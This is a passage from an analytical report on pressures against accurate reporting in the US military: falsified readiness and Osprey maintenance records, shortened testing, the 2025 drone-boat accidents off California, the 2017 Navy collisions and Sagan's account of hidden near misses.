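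The study drew on earlier War College research, which found in 2002 that higher headquarters required company commanders to fit 297 days of training into 256 available days. A company that did nothing else could have completed at most 86 per cent of this training. Ten years later the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all the mandatory training and administration in the cycle that prepared them to deploy. These companies could either admit that they had not finished or falsely report that they had.

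Most of Wong and Gerras's discussions with officers began with denials of false reporting. After about 20 minutes, the officers started to talk of "fudging" or "checking the box", and then gave examples. One captain described squads that had to complete online courses after leave. Each squad picked its cleverest member, who took the course nine times and printed nine certificates. Officers also invented dates for counselling sessions that had not taken place. Pentagon staff who received the data told Wong and Gerras that they did not believe it, and some had sent in similar data when they served in units.

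Two of the examples concern readiness. A captain recalled that for months he told a logistics meeting that 90 per cent of his vehicles were working, although he knew they would all break down if ordered to move. He was describing a box on a slide, not the formal rating, in which 90 per cent is the lowest figure that earns level 1. A colonel described assessments of the foreign units that American forces were training. The ratings fell when a new American unit arrived and rose as it prepared to leave, which suggests that they depended as much on the assessor's tour of duty as on the foreign unit's ability.

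Other examples are closer to the case of the harbour boat. Some troops did not report contact with the enemy because each report required a slide presentation that they thought was useless. Some companies in one battalion returned artillery fire without an accurate location for the target, and people in the battalion knew and kept quiet. One officer called this "the norm". The equivalent for an autonomous system would be an unsanctioned change to a software setting that a whole unit accepts, though nothing in the study involves software.

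Some officers took more care with reports that they knew someone would use. One said that his colleagues sent prompt and accurate reports when troops were in a fight or needed evacuation, because they knew why someone wanted the information. Another was careful with anything his battalion or brigade commander would use, but accepted "a margin of error" in data that went to a staff and did not affect any decision. If crews think the same way about anomalies, they will report them carefully only when they can see engineers act on the reports.

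Wong and Gerras attribute the rest partly to what psychologists call ethical fading, in which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. An officer who would not lie to a superior's face may falsely tick a box on a form, and does so more easily after the hundredth form. Officers also justified false reports to themselves as protecting their soldiers' leave or correcting a stupid demand. Some admitted to more self-interested motives. One said that a commander who truthfully reported 85 per cent would look like a failure beside colleagues who all reported 100, and another compared the officers around such a person to vultures.

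The study is good evidence that these practices existed in several parts of the Army and that officers found them ordinary, but it cannot show how common they were. Wong and Gerras describe no random sample, give no count of who admitted what and did not check the stories against records. Their selected quotations are not enough to support the claim that officers routinely lie, and they have even less evidence that the whole US military has the problem. However, the admissions were against the speakers' interests, and a War College study in 1970 had also found inaccurate reporting at every rank it sampled. Most of the examples concern paperwork that officers thought pointless, so crews may be less willing to hide a fault that could hurt someone than these examples suggest.

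### The V-22 squadron

A US Marine Corps squadron falsified more consequential records in the winter of 2000–2001. It flew the V-22 Osprey, a transport aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Osprey crashes killed 19 Marines in Arizona in April 2000 and four in North Carolina that December, and the programme was at risk of cancellation. According to a US House of Representatives hearing record, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation had already cautioned that the aircraft's reliability and availability needed more work before it was ready for the fleet. The programme had to prove that both were good enough, and the squadron's maintenance figures were relevant evidence.

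The Osprey squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Odin Leberman, told his Marines to falsify maintenance records. Someone secretly taped him saying that, because the programme was in jeopardy, "we need to lie or manipulate the data", CBS News reported in *More Bad News For The Osprey*. An anonymous sender mailed the tape and a letter to the Navy secretary's office. Marine Corps officials received copies on 12 January 2001, according to the Department of Defense's *Marine Corps to Investigate Osprey Squadron* (2001), and Leberman lost his command within days. He maintained that he had not compromised safety, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Officer Defends Osprey Orders*.

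The Pentagon's inspector general investigated for six months, conducting 700 interviews and reviewing 3,000 maintenance documents and more than 219,000 emails. The investigators confirmed that the squadron had falsified maintenance records and readiness data from 20 December to 11 January. The falsification began after the second crash, so it caused neither crash. The investigators concluded that Leberman acted because he perceived pressure from his superiors and believed he was doing what they wanted. However, CBS News reported that the investigators found no evidence that anyone senior to him had ordered or suggested it. A few officers in the squadron knew about the falsification but neither corrected nor reported it.

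The Marine Corps charged eight men, from a warrant officer to the major general who commanded the air wing. The accused chose individual hearings before a senior general instead of a formal trial. He found three of them liable, according to the trade publication AIN's *Officers found liable in Marine Osprey inquiry*. Leberman and the colonel above him received letters of reprimand, the colonel because he should have known that the reports were false. The senior general found a maintenance officer derelict but did not punish him, and dismissed the charges against the other five, among them a former assistant manager of the V-22 programme.

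All Ospreys were grounded after the December crash, so the false entries could not have put an unfit aircraft into the air during those three weeks. They could only make the aircraft look better on paper while its future was in doubt. That makes the case a fairly clear example of a readiness figure being used to serve a programme instead of a mission. It also shows how little such pressure needs to be stated. The commander acted on his own initiative, so a search of the 219,000 emails for an order would have found none.

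Several people had to enter false data about the Osprey, and one of them objected enough to record the conversation. On an autonomous boat, a single technician can reload the software without anyone else signing for it. Fewer people would then know of an unsanctioned change, so an anonymous letter would be less likely.

Exposure did not end the problems with accuracy. The Pentagon's inspector general later audited V-22 readiness reports and found that Marine squadron commanders had "submitted incomplete or inaccurate readiness reports" in fiscal years 2009 to 2011, according to the watchdog group POGO's *Recent Watchdog Reports Call into Question V-22 Safety*. The finding is now old, and the inaccuracies may not have been deliberate. More recent audits have focused more on the condition of the forces than on the accuracy of their reports. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office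 identified 12 persistent readiness challenges, and it has found that US readiness declined over two decades, in part because the services had to maintain old systems while they bought new ones, the Congressional Research Service notes. Units in that position have more real deficiencies to disclose or hide.

### A new test for would-be generals

On 22 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Joint Warfighter Evaluation, another measure that officers seeking promotion will have to consider. It tests how well colonels and Navy captains eligible for promotion to one-star rank plan operations, make decisions and lead in simulated combat, according to Military Times' *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (2026). It does not measure the readiness of an officer's unit or the accuracy of the unit's reports.

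Each service has its own version of the test, and internal plans obtained by Fox News cover roughly 2,800 officers in all. Army colonels will take a written test and then play a digital wargame, both remotely. Navy captains will travel to the Naval War College for three hours of writing and a two-to-three-hour wargame. The Marine Corps plans an eight-hour remote assessment on a platform that uses AI. A sixth version, from the Joint Staff, will test 50 to 60 students at its college and end with an in-person exercise, according to Anews' *Pentagon chief announces new test for promotions to general* (2026).

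The first tests are due between February and June 2027, before the promotion boards that summer. The Pentagon has not decided how much the results will count. The adviser in charge, Stuart Scheller, said existing performance reports would remain the "bedrock" of promotion, as Military Times reported.

The evaluation could make officers more or less candid. A wargame score does not depend on how many of an officer's boats were working, so a board that gave it weight would have less reason to rely on a reputation built on good figures. But a few hours of simulated combat can reveal little about whether a colonel grounded a suspect system or told subordinates to keep quiet about it. Under the multitask model, adding a reward for fighting skill still leaves candour unscored.

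Competition for the posts is also likely to grow. *Pentagon chief set to announce additional cuts in senior officer positions* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) reports that in late September Hegseth was preparing to cut the number of positions for generals and admirals by 20 per cent. Officers told Wong and Gerras that an earlier cut in the Army's size had made them less willing to be the one who reported bad news. The planned cuts are therefore a reason to expect more pressure on the figures, but the first promotion boards to use the new test have not yet met.

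### Why planners need the figure

Ratings are still worth keeping. A headquarters that must send one of three boat companies to a threatened port tonight needs to know which of them has crews, working boats and recent practice. Without a common scale, it would have to call each commander and compare their confidence. Reports from Marine units feed into crisis planning, the worldwide allocation of forces and the budget, according to the Marine Corps University's *Commanders Readiness Handbook* (2020). Congress relies on readiness when it decides the size of the forces and which weapons to buy. An honest low rating can also prevent an unready unit from being sent into combat.

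Adding unexplained behaviour to the "not ready if" column would make the rating cover autonomy and give planners a more accurate figure. However, it would also give crews a new reason to stay silent, because one report about a shared recognition model could take a company from level 1 to level 4 overnight. Under the present rules, crews can at least mention the buoy without affecting the rating.

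The Army already has a reporting level that might ease this conflict. A unit that headquarters has withdrawn for re-equipping or conversion reports level 5 instead of level 4, so planners know that it is unavailable and that its commander is not to blame. The Army could create a similar category for units that ground a system while engineers investigate it. Inspectors could check that units use the category honestly by comparing the software on a few boats with the approved version. Wong and Gerras recommend this kind of sampling and auditing for routine matters, instead of another officer's signature.

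## Programme schedules and testing under deadline

The fault that turns the harbour boat towards buoys was in its recognition model before the unit loaded the model. Testers might have found it by running the boat past enough buoys at dusk, but the number of runs they could make depended on how long the programme office gave them before the delivery date. Some of the public evidence on testing under deadline concerns autonomous boats, but the audits cover weapon programmes of every kind, and the best-investigated accidents involve a crewed destroyer and missile batteries operated by soldiers.

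### How a date reaches the test range

Congress funds the US forces by fiscal year, and a programme office that wants next year's money has to promise a delivery date early and show progress towards it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews those promises annually. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the costliest programmes and reports that the average time to deliver a capability has risen to more than 12 years. Some large programmes had postponed interim milestones but kept their delivery dates. GAO doubts that those dates are realistic and expects the average delivery time to rise further.

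If software arrives late and the delivery date does not move, the remaining work, much of it testing, has to fit into less time. Suppose the harbour boat's contractor plans four months of tests with 60 runs at dusk, but the recognition model arrives three months late, leaving one month and 15 runs. If a fault turns the boat towards a buoy on one dusk run in 50, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 70% for 60 runs and 26% for 15.

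| Dusk runs | Chance of seeing the fault | Highest fault rate that a clean record leaves plausible (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70% | 5% |
| 15 | 26% | 18% |
| 5 | 10% | 45% |

A programme office that reports "15 runs, no anomalies" may be telling the truth, but a boat that misbehaves on 18 per cent of its runs would still produce that record about one time in 20. GAO documents the slipping milestones, but the claim that they lead to shorter tests is an inference.

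Programmes can also start late, less visibly, by promising technology that does not work yet. The Pentagon has a rapid route for prototypes and early fielding that programmes should complete within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, which their engineers had to finish developing within the same five years. GAO recommended that such programmes start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Department of Defense agreed. The Department has also agreed to many of GAO's earlier recommendations on testing and development, dating back to 2022, but has not fully carried them out. In a December 2025 review of weapons testing, GAO again called on the Department to update its policies.

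A demonstration for an admiral or a senator creates another deadline, and the programme office can seldom move it. The people preparing it have good reason to avoid the conditions in which the system fails, which are the ones testers look for. Official tests can also end up avoiding those conditions. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes the Navy's 1980s trials of Aegis, the combat system that tracks aircraft for its warships. Threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell that one was coming when other aircraft left the range. GAO auditors concluded at the time that crews could work out the rough direction, timing and type of attack.

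A contractor paid on delivery does better by handing over twelve boats on 1 June with a list of faults than twelve sound ones in July. The programme office may accept the boats with these faults because it also has a deadline to meet. An anomaly on the list then becomes a "known issue", with a workaround for now and a repair in some later version.

That decision is often sensible, since no complex software is free of faults. But it can discourage later reports, because an operator who describes the turn towards the buoy will hear that the engineers already know about it, and nobody may check whether the latest turn had the same cause. The decision also depends on a guess about how crews will use the system. In the 1991 Gulf War, specialists knew that the Patriot air defence system's computer lost precision when it ran for a long time. They had written a patch but gave it low priority because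 they doubted that operators would go so long without restarting the computer. A Patriot battery then failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia.

In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A battery also locked on to a third aircraft, whose pilot destroyed the battery's radar site with a missile. Crews had already seen in training exercises that the system had trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. According to Ding, a Pentagon task force wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. Because the Patriot could engage targets automatically, these cases resemble accidents with autonomous weapons more closely than most accidents with crewed equipment do.

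### The drone boats off California

In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a $1 billion programme to acquire thousands of air and sea drones. By the summer of 2025 the programme was running short of time. The Navy was testing the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a small uncrewed boat built by BlackSea Technologies with autonomy software from other companies. Three tests off California that year went wrong, and almost everything known about them comes from journalists.

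In May the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, software made by the defence company Anduril, when boats rejected their inputs and went idle. Personnel worked overnight to tow them in, finishing at nine the next morning. Four sailors put warnings in a routine follow-up report, which alleged that company representatives had misguided the military. Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the account in The Wall Street Journal, which saw the report. The sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. The Navy maintained that it had handled the exercise safely, and Anduril maintained that such problems are typical of weapons development.

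On 23 June, at about 3:28 p.m., a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine came on. It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the boat's captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. The crews should have kept the autonomy software off as a precaution until the boats were well out to sea, according to an account quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*.

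During a July test that Reuters described as designed to showcase the Pentagon's best autonomous boats, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat struck its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. BlackSea had built one of the boats and its rival Saronic the other. This appears to have been the first high-profile accidental collision between two drone vessels, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

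The two reported accounts of the causes do not quite match. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that a Navy spokesperson attributed the capsizing to an "inadvertent command" that started the engine, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent it. An anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the capsizing and the collision resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. If that is right, the fault lay partly in how two companies' products worked together, and neither company could have found all of it by testing only its own product.

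Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that, after the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. The unit is the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests. No official gave a reason for the pause, and Reuters did not report whose software was running on either boat, so the pause does not show that L3Harris's software was to blame. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

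The Navy command that ran the June test confirmed the capsizing to DefenseScoop and said that it had held a safety stand-down and was adding safety procedures, but it would not confirm that the vessel was a GARC. When Reuters asked about both accidents, the Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the causes or the paused contract. The public learned of the capsizing about a week later because people spoke to DefenseScoop, and learned of the collision on 20 August because Reuters obtained videos, which two of its sources verified.

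The pressure on the programme is well documented. In April the Navy office that buys drone boats praised a successful software demonstration on LinkedIn, and the deputy defence secretary's chief of staff replied that he had "a feeling that there are changes in this program's future". In June the Navy's acting chief visited BlackSea's factory and praised the boats. In July the deputy secretary questioned Navy officials about whether such vessels were worth their cost, and Congress passed a bill with almost $5 billion for maritime autonomy. By August the buying office was under review and could have been shut down. The Navy had also dismissed the admiral in charge after its inspector general upheld a complaint against him, but nothing published connects that with the accidents.

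The idea that any of this affected the tests is an inference. The account on Isegoria puts the June test less than two months before Replicator's deadline and adds that "the pressure was building", but the deadline may not have caused the accident. No published source describes anyone cutting a test short to save time, ignoring a warning in order to meet a deadline or hiding an anomaly from engineers. New boats also malfunction in trials that have plenty of time, and trials are meant to find such faults. The documents that could settle the matter, such as the test plans and any requests for more time, are not public.

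The sailors' report in May is a rare case of service members putting their concerns about an autonomous system in writing. They may have risked unusually little by doing so. The Navy already required a follow-up report, so they did not have to initiate one, and much of the blame fell on an outside company. A sailor who had to report that a colleague had left the autonomy software on during a tow would risk more.

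### Ding's argument about weak feedback

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that accidents become more likely when the people who write military software hear from its users too late to change the design, even if no one hides anything. He contrasts the "waterfall" model with iterative development. In the waterfall model, officials fix the requirements first, and the contractor then designs, builds and tests the system in that order. Operators mostly see it at the end. In iterative development, users try early versions and engineers revise them repeatedly.

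Ding argues that late feedback from operators causes harm in three ways. Designers produce controls that confuse people under stress. They also fail to discover conditions that any operator could have told them about, such as a Patriot crew leaving its computer on for days. And when operators do find a fault during final testing, changing the design has become too slow and expensive. A fault that would take six months to repair is much more likely to be left as a known issue if delivery is a month away.

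Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on the Navy's Aegis system for the contractor RCA in the 1970s and had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but it was built without that feature. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes reported that an approaching aircraft was descending towards them when Aegis's own data showed it climbing. They shot down the aircraft, an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The 153-page official investigation report refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

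Ding contrasts his explanation with two older ones. In normal accidents theory, some accidents are inevitable in systems that are highly complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure spreads before anyone can stop it. According to research on high reliability organisations, experienced crews can run such systems safely if they learn from failures and can depart from procedure when necessary. Both explanations focus on what happens after a system enters service. If Ding is right, a unit that reported every problem candidly would still have accidents, because its reports would reach engineers too late for them to act.

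### The steering system of USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly to port near Singapore and hit the tanker Alnic MC. Ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the navigation and steering system to its backup mode, which let crew at different stations take over the steering. The sailors became confused about which station controlled each propeller's thrust. Their only controls were touch screens, with no mechanical throttles whose position they could feel.

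The Navy at first blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board later concluded that the touch-screen system's design had made the operators' errors more likely. Northrop Grumman had supplied the system under a contract announced in 2008, and the Navy's own experts on human factors (how people use machines) had no part in its modernisation. Operators told investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. They also ignored fault warnings because they found the displays hard to read. The captain had got used to backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards, partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions during sea trials.

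Operators had evidently found the problems and worked around them. A workaround protects the crew who invent it, at least for a while, but the designer learns nothing from it. After the collision the Navy surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The admiral responsible for the ship programmes called this the "number-one feedback from the fleet". Ding's account does not make clear whether anyone had reported this before, or to whom.

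There is also good evidence for the rival explanations. The safety board found that the sailors on the bridge were acutely fatigued, and investigators found that the crew lacked training on the system. Ships based in the western Pacific were understaffed and busy. A rested, well-trained crew might have avoided the collision. Ding answers that the technical documentation was so poor that even an excellent crew would have struggled. He adds that the captain's departure from the normal mode made the ship less safe, whereas researchers who study high reliability count such freedom as a strength. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because those researchers credit experienced operators who understand their system, and the captain did not fully understand his.

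Ding's argument is more convincing here than normal accidents theory, because many of the faults were predictable. Replacing throttles with touch screens, for example, went against design principles that the Navy's own specialists already held. Some features of the accident do fit normal accidents theory: the system was needlessly complex, with separate transfer of control for each propeller, and the ship was in one of the world's most crowded shipping lanes. But the theory is about surprising interactions, so an accident that specialists could have foreseen is poor evidence for it.

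The McCain case therefore supports the claim that a bad design made a tired and undertrained crew more likely to lose control. It gives less support to the claim that the waterfall model produced that design, because a waterfall project could have consulted the human factors experts before fixing the requirements, and an iterative one could have ignored them. Ding examined three cases of accidents with waterfall software and one success with iterative software, so he cannot show how often waterfall software works safely or iterative software fails.

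Ding's example of success is the planning tool that the US Air Force used for the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. The tool struggled as the number of flights grew, and engineers in regular contact with its users repaired it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that the operation lasted only 17 days and that a failure would have been less dangerous than a mistake by a weapon. He also presents no evidence that a deadline shaped the McCain's steering system. The McCain case shows the harm that weak feedback can cause, but a short schedule is only one possible reason for weak feedback.

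Even the sailors on the McCain's bridge did not understand what their ship was doing. An operator ashore who watches five boats on a screen has less information than they had, so the lesson about confusing displays probably applies more strongly to autonomous craft. The lesson about blame may also apply. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but nobody who had bought or developed the system was held to account. A programme office that expects the same outcome has less to fear from a fault that appears after delivery than from a late delivery.

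### The deadlines of 2026

In July 2025 Hegseth ordered the Army to equip every squad, its smallest regular unit, with small one-way attack drones by 1 October 2026, the start of the next fiscal year. With seven months left, Army officials were still working out how to train the operators and how many drones a squad could carry, according to Breaking Defense's *Training, logistics and property accountability* (2026).

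Manufacturers quickly fell behind schedule. In March 2026 a programme manager told senators that units would receive 30,000 drones over the next five months, MeriTalk reported. By 25 August the Pentagon had received 13,440 (60 per cent) of the 22,320 drones it had ordered from the first competition, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). The schedule had called for all of them to arrive within four and a half months. A shortage of parts that comply with US restrictions on Chinese components probably caused the delay, so it isn't evidence of more careful testing. The online tracker also counted drones from three makers as delivered while inspection was still pending. The first company to complete its order was rewarded with another for 2,000 drones.

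It is unclear whether the Army met the squad deadline. On 17 September Colonel Gregory Merkl, who directs the effort, told reporters that the Army had fielded 10,000 drones and was fielding 30,000 more, enough to supply every squad by the end of the month. He also said that the Army could operate drones at platoon level throughout the force but still had to qualify pilots in the squads, according to MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones*. No published count appears to confirm that the remaining drones arrived on time. Even if they did, many squads did not yet have anyone qualified to fly them.

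Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this split when superiors measure one duty and not the other, although the Army may just have found training slower than buying. Without training, operators cannot easily tell whether an anomaly comes from a software fault or a mistake. The same order also set a deadline of the end of 2026 for supplying all 12 division headquarters with drones and payloads launched from aircraft, vehicles or vessels. The Army has supplied 11, according to UA.News' *US Army delivers Launched Effects to 11 of 12 divisions*.

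Software has even shorter deadlines. Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, issued in January 2026, calls for the Department to be able to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. That period has to cover security checks, installation and any testing for military use, and a tester who needs longer has to ask for an exception. The target concerns general-purpose models more than the software that steers a boat. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new command also has a deadline, 1 October 2027.

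### The case for moving quickly

Delay also kills people. West and Metz (2026) told senators in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* that small attack drones now cause most casualties in Ukraine. An army without these drones is at a disadvantage against an enemy who has them. In October 2025 Daniel Driscoll, then Army secretary, argued that the Army could not wait to innovate "until Americans are dying on the battlefield" (DefenseScoop). Homeland Security News Wire's *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* reports that Ukrainian drone operators outperformed opposing American troops in an exercise in Germany in the spring of 2026. The Ukrainians had more than four years of combat practice, so the result supports early training at least as strongly as early delivery.

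Speed can also improve testing. West and Metz, who ran the Pentagon's drone-buying programme, described manufacturers working directly with frontline test units and revising their drones weekly or monthly. Ding wants similar early contact with users. GAO also recommends that programmes field a basic version and improve it in cycles. Most of the programmes it surveyed reported using feedback from users, but few had agreements with those users covering development.

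With the harbour boat, testers could make five dusk runs a week for 12 weeks instead of 60 runs at the end. They would still have a 70 per cent chance of finding a fault that was there from the start, but they would have a 26 per cent chance of finding it by the end of the third week, with nine weeks left to repair it. The 2025 boat accidents can be seen as another example of finding problems early. They happened in trials, nobody was seriously hurt, and the Navy had the chance to correct the boats before relying on them in a war.

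The calculation changes if the contractor also updates the software every week. If the final update introduces a fault, testers have only five runs in which to find it and a 10 per cent chance of doing so. Automated tests can repeat old scenarios on each new version, but they catch only behaviour that somebody thought to test for. Frequent trials therefore make an autonomous system safer only if the final version gets enough runs of its own, which requires someone to be able to delay delivery.

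## Pressure from commanders

Command pressure is the effect of a superior's stated or inferred wishes on what subordinates do and report. A tester usually needs a superior's agreement to delay a delivery, as does an operator who wants the harbour boat taken off patrol. The pressure can occur without any order to hide anything, as in the Osprey squadron, whose commander acted on what he believed his superiors wanted. Most of the evidence below comes from US Navy warships with large crews, so applying it to drones and uncrewed boats is largely inference.

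### Silence without an order

Suppose an admiral is due to watch the boats on Saturday, and on Thursday evening the boat's operator tells the unit commander about the turn towards the buoy. The commander asks, "But we're still good for Saturday?" The commander may only want to know the answer, but the operator can tell which answer would be welcome and may not mention the next turn.

The operator has reason to guess carefully because the commander influences the operator's appraisal. A more senior officer writes the commander's appraisal, and that officer sees a problem if the commander grounds the boats but a success if they run, because nobody sees the risk. A superior's irritation about a report can lower an appraisal that never mentions the report, so the subordinate cannot prove the connection and the superior may not be aware of it.

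Short command tours further weaken the incentive to report faults. A commander with six months left who reports a fault in the recognition model that takes nine months to repair loses the patrols, and the successor gets the repaired boat. In the reporting inequality, B is close to zero for the commander but unchanged for the unit. The incentive reverses at the start of a tour, when a new commander can still blame a fault on the last one. Wong and Gerras heard of a similar pattern from the colonel who noticed that foreign units' ratings fell whenever a new American unit arrived to train them. This is an inference from how military careers work, and a commander who expects to return to the same community of officers may take a longer view.

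Fear of losing command has a firmer basis. On 12 February 2025 the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman collided with a merchant ship near Port Said, Egypt. The U.S. Navy dismissed the captain about a week later, but investigators did not complete their report until 19 March, according to Marine Corps Times (2025). The Navy cited a loss of confidence in his ability to command, which may well have been justified, since the investigators later concluded that he had left safe navigation to others. But other captains could see that a career can end before an investigation is complete. A captain has no choice about disclosing a collision but can keep quiet about a near miss that only the crew saw.

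Commanders can face criminal charges as well as dismissal. The captains of the two destroyers in the fatal collisions of 2017 faced charges that included negligent homicide, though the Navy later dropped the homicide charges. A U.S. Naval Institute blog noted the charges and complained that the Navy holds commanders responsible only up to the middle ranks.

Sailors on watch aboard the aircraft carrier Truman were worried about its speed, but none of them told the officer in charge of the bridge, the navigator or the captain. The ship was behind schedule and moving at 19 knots through crowded water. At that speed it would have needed almost a mile and a half to stop, according to a news report carried by Fine Day Radio. Sailors described a culture of "just get it done". Many on the deck watch slept two to four hours a day, and the investigators judged that colleagues who claimed five to seven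 were overstating it. The Navy's rule calls for the chance to sleep seven and a half hours. The watch teams were also inexperienced, and the investigators concluded that they failed to recognise some of the errors, so fear of speaking up does not fully explain why sailors did not report problems.

The most senior officers are also reluctant to stop a mission. Bryan Clark, a former Navy planner, said in CSBA's *Can-do, never-say-no culture undermines Navy readiness, review says* that decisions to refuse a deployment tend to rise to the chief of naval operations, the Navy's top officer. Nobody below wants to tell the chief that they cannot deploy.

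### The ships based in Japan

Four US warships, three of them based in Japan, had serious accidents in the western Pacific in 2017. One ran aground in January, and another collided with a fishing boat in May after turning in front of it. The destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain collided with merchant ships in June and August, killing 17 sailors. Confusing steering controls contributed to the McCain collision, but the Navy's reviewers also found that the organisation had stopped refusing work.

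A warship's crew must periodically earn certifications in areas such as seamanship and air defence. In *Navy Readiness*, Pendleton (2017) told senators on behalf of GAO how many of these certifications had expired among cruisers and destroyers in Japan. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) reports similar findings based on a different count.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
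|---|---|---|---|
| Certifications expired | 7% (January 2015) | 37% (June 2017) | Pendleton |
| Certifications completed | 93% (2014) | 62% (2016) | U.S. Navy |
| Average days at sea per cruiser or destroyer | 116 (2015) | 162 (2016) | U.S. Navy |

More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had lapsed at least five months earlier. The Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certifications and the McCain six of ten, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017), although the Navy objected to these findings. Cruisers and destroyers based in the United States were scheduled to spend 26 per cent of their time training. Those based in Japan had no scheduled training time, and their crews trained when they could.

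Headquarters let a ship with a lapsed certification sail if it had a "risk assessment mitigation plan", which was supposed to explain the danger and how the crew would limit it. Nearly every ship in Japan had at least one. The Navy's reviewers found that the plans almost always listed lack of training time as the cause and rescheduled training as the remedy. The ships then went back to sea, where operations displaced the rescheduled training too. Operational demands caused 84 training events to be cancelled.

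Requests for ships came from several sources, and the reviewers found that "every task was a priority". The same fleet commander was responsible for preparing the ships and for sending them out, so nobody whose main job was training could hold one back. Crews thought their captain could not say no, whatever the consequences for the ship. Success made the problem worse, because completed missions and a slowly falling number of mishaps reassured senior officers that their earlier decisions had been right. According to Defense Daily, a second Navy study, the Strategic Readiness Review, called this "normalization-of-deviation", in which each departure from the standard becomes the baseline for the next.

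The lapses were already on record, and GAO had warned in 2015 that the ships had no dedicated training periods. The Pentagon replied that it had revised the schedules, but two years later the new schedules for cruisers and destroyers were still under review. In workplace climate surveys, sailors on 21 of the 22 ships based in Japan had complained of exhaustion, stress or lack of sleep. The collisions are therefore stronger evidence that superiors under pressure receive reports and continue operations anyway than that pressure suppresses reports. The two problems are connected, though, because a captain whose earlier mitigation plans changed nothing has little reason to make the next one candid.

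Some information did get lost as it moved up the chain of command. When assessors tested the Fitzgerald's crew in February 2017, four months before the ship's collision, they noted by hand in exercise after exercise that the bridge communicated poorly with other stations, but their summary did not mention it. Many members of visiting inspection teams told the reviewers that they wanted to avoid "putting Sailors on report" before the sailors had a chance to improve. This kept captains and headquarters from seeing trends. Ships' own records also contained, on average, only 18 per cent of the material defects that a Navy inspection board found. The reviewers took this as a sign that crews did not know their equipment well enough, which is a different problem from concealment, and a promise of immunity would not solve it.

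Speaking up did not always change the outcome, either. The McCain's second-in-command and navigator recommended bringing a larger, specialised navigation team on watch at 5 a.m. The captain chose 6 a.m., partly to let the crew rest, and stayed on the bridge himself as a precaution. The ship collided at about 5.24 a.m., before the larger team came on watch.

A small drone unit may have no certification to lose. The closest equivalent to a mitigation plan is probably the programme office's list of known issues. Like a mitigation plan, the list allows equipment to stay in use even though nobody has set aside time for the promised fix.

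### Sagan and the aircraft carriers

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* that military organisations have reasons to hide near misses even from themselves. He used American archives to study accidents and false alarms involving nuclear weapons. He built on normal accidents theory but gave more weight to the conflicting interests of people inside the organisation.

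His argument starts from the fact that an organisation can learn only from events that are reported to it accurately. The people closest to a near miss are the most likely to be blamed, so they have a reason to leave it out or describe it as harmless. Their commander has a reason to present it as proof that the safeguards worked. The causes are often ambiguous enough to support either version, and secrecy keeps other units and outsiders from checking. Senior officers then make decisions from a record of these edited accounts, which can mislead them even if nobody knows the whole truth and conceals it.

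Sagan describes a false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. The wrong alarm sounded at Volk Field in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer in a car stopped them before they took off. An organisation can count the event as a success because somebody caught the error, or as evidence that the system came close to a disaster its designers had not imagined. Sagan argues that an organisation that fears blame will prefer the first reading.

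The Navy's reviewers found a milder example in 2017. In a 2013 safety briefing, analysts had told senior leaders that there was no apparent link between training and the mishap rate. The reviewers re-examined the raw data and concluded that the analysis was too crude to support this claim. The analysts' finding was convenient for a fleet short of training time, though nothing suggests that they meant to mislead anyone.

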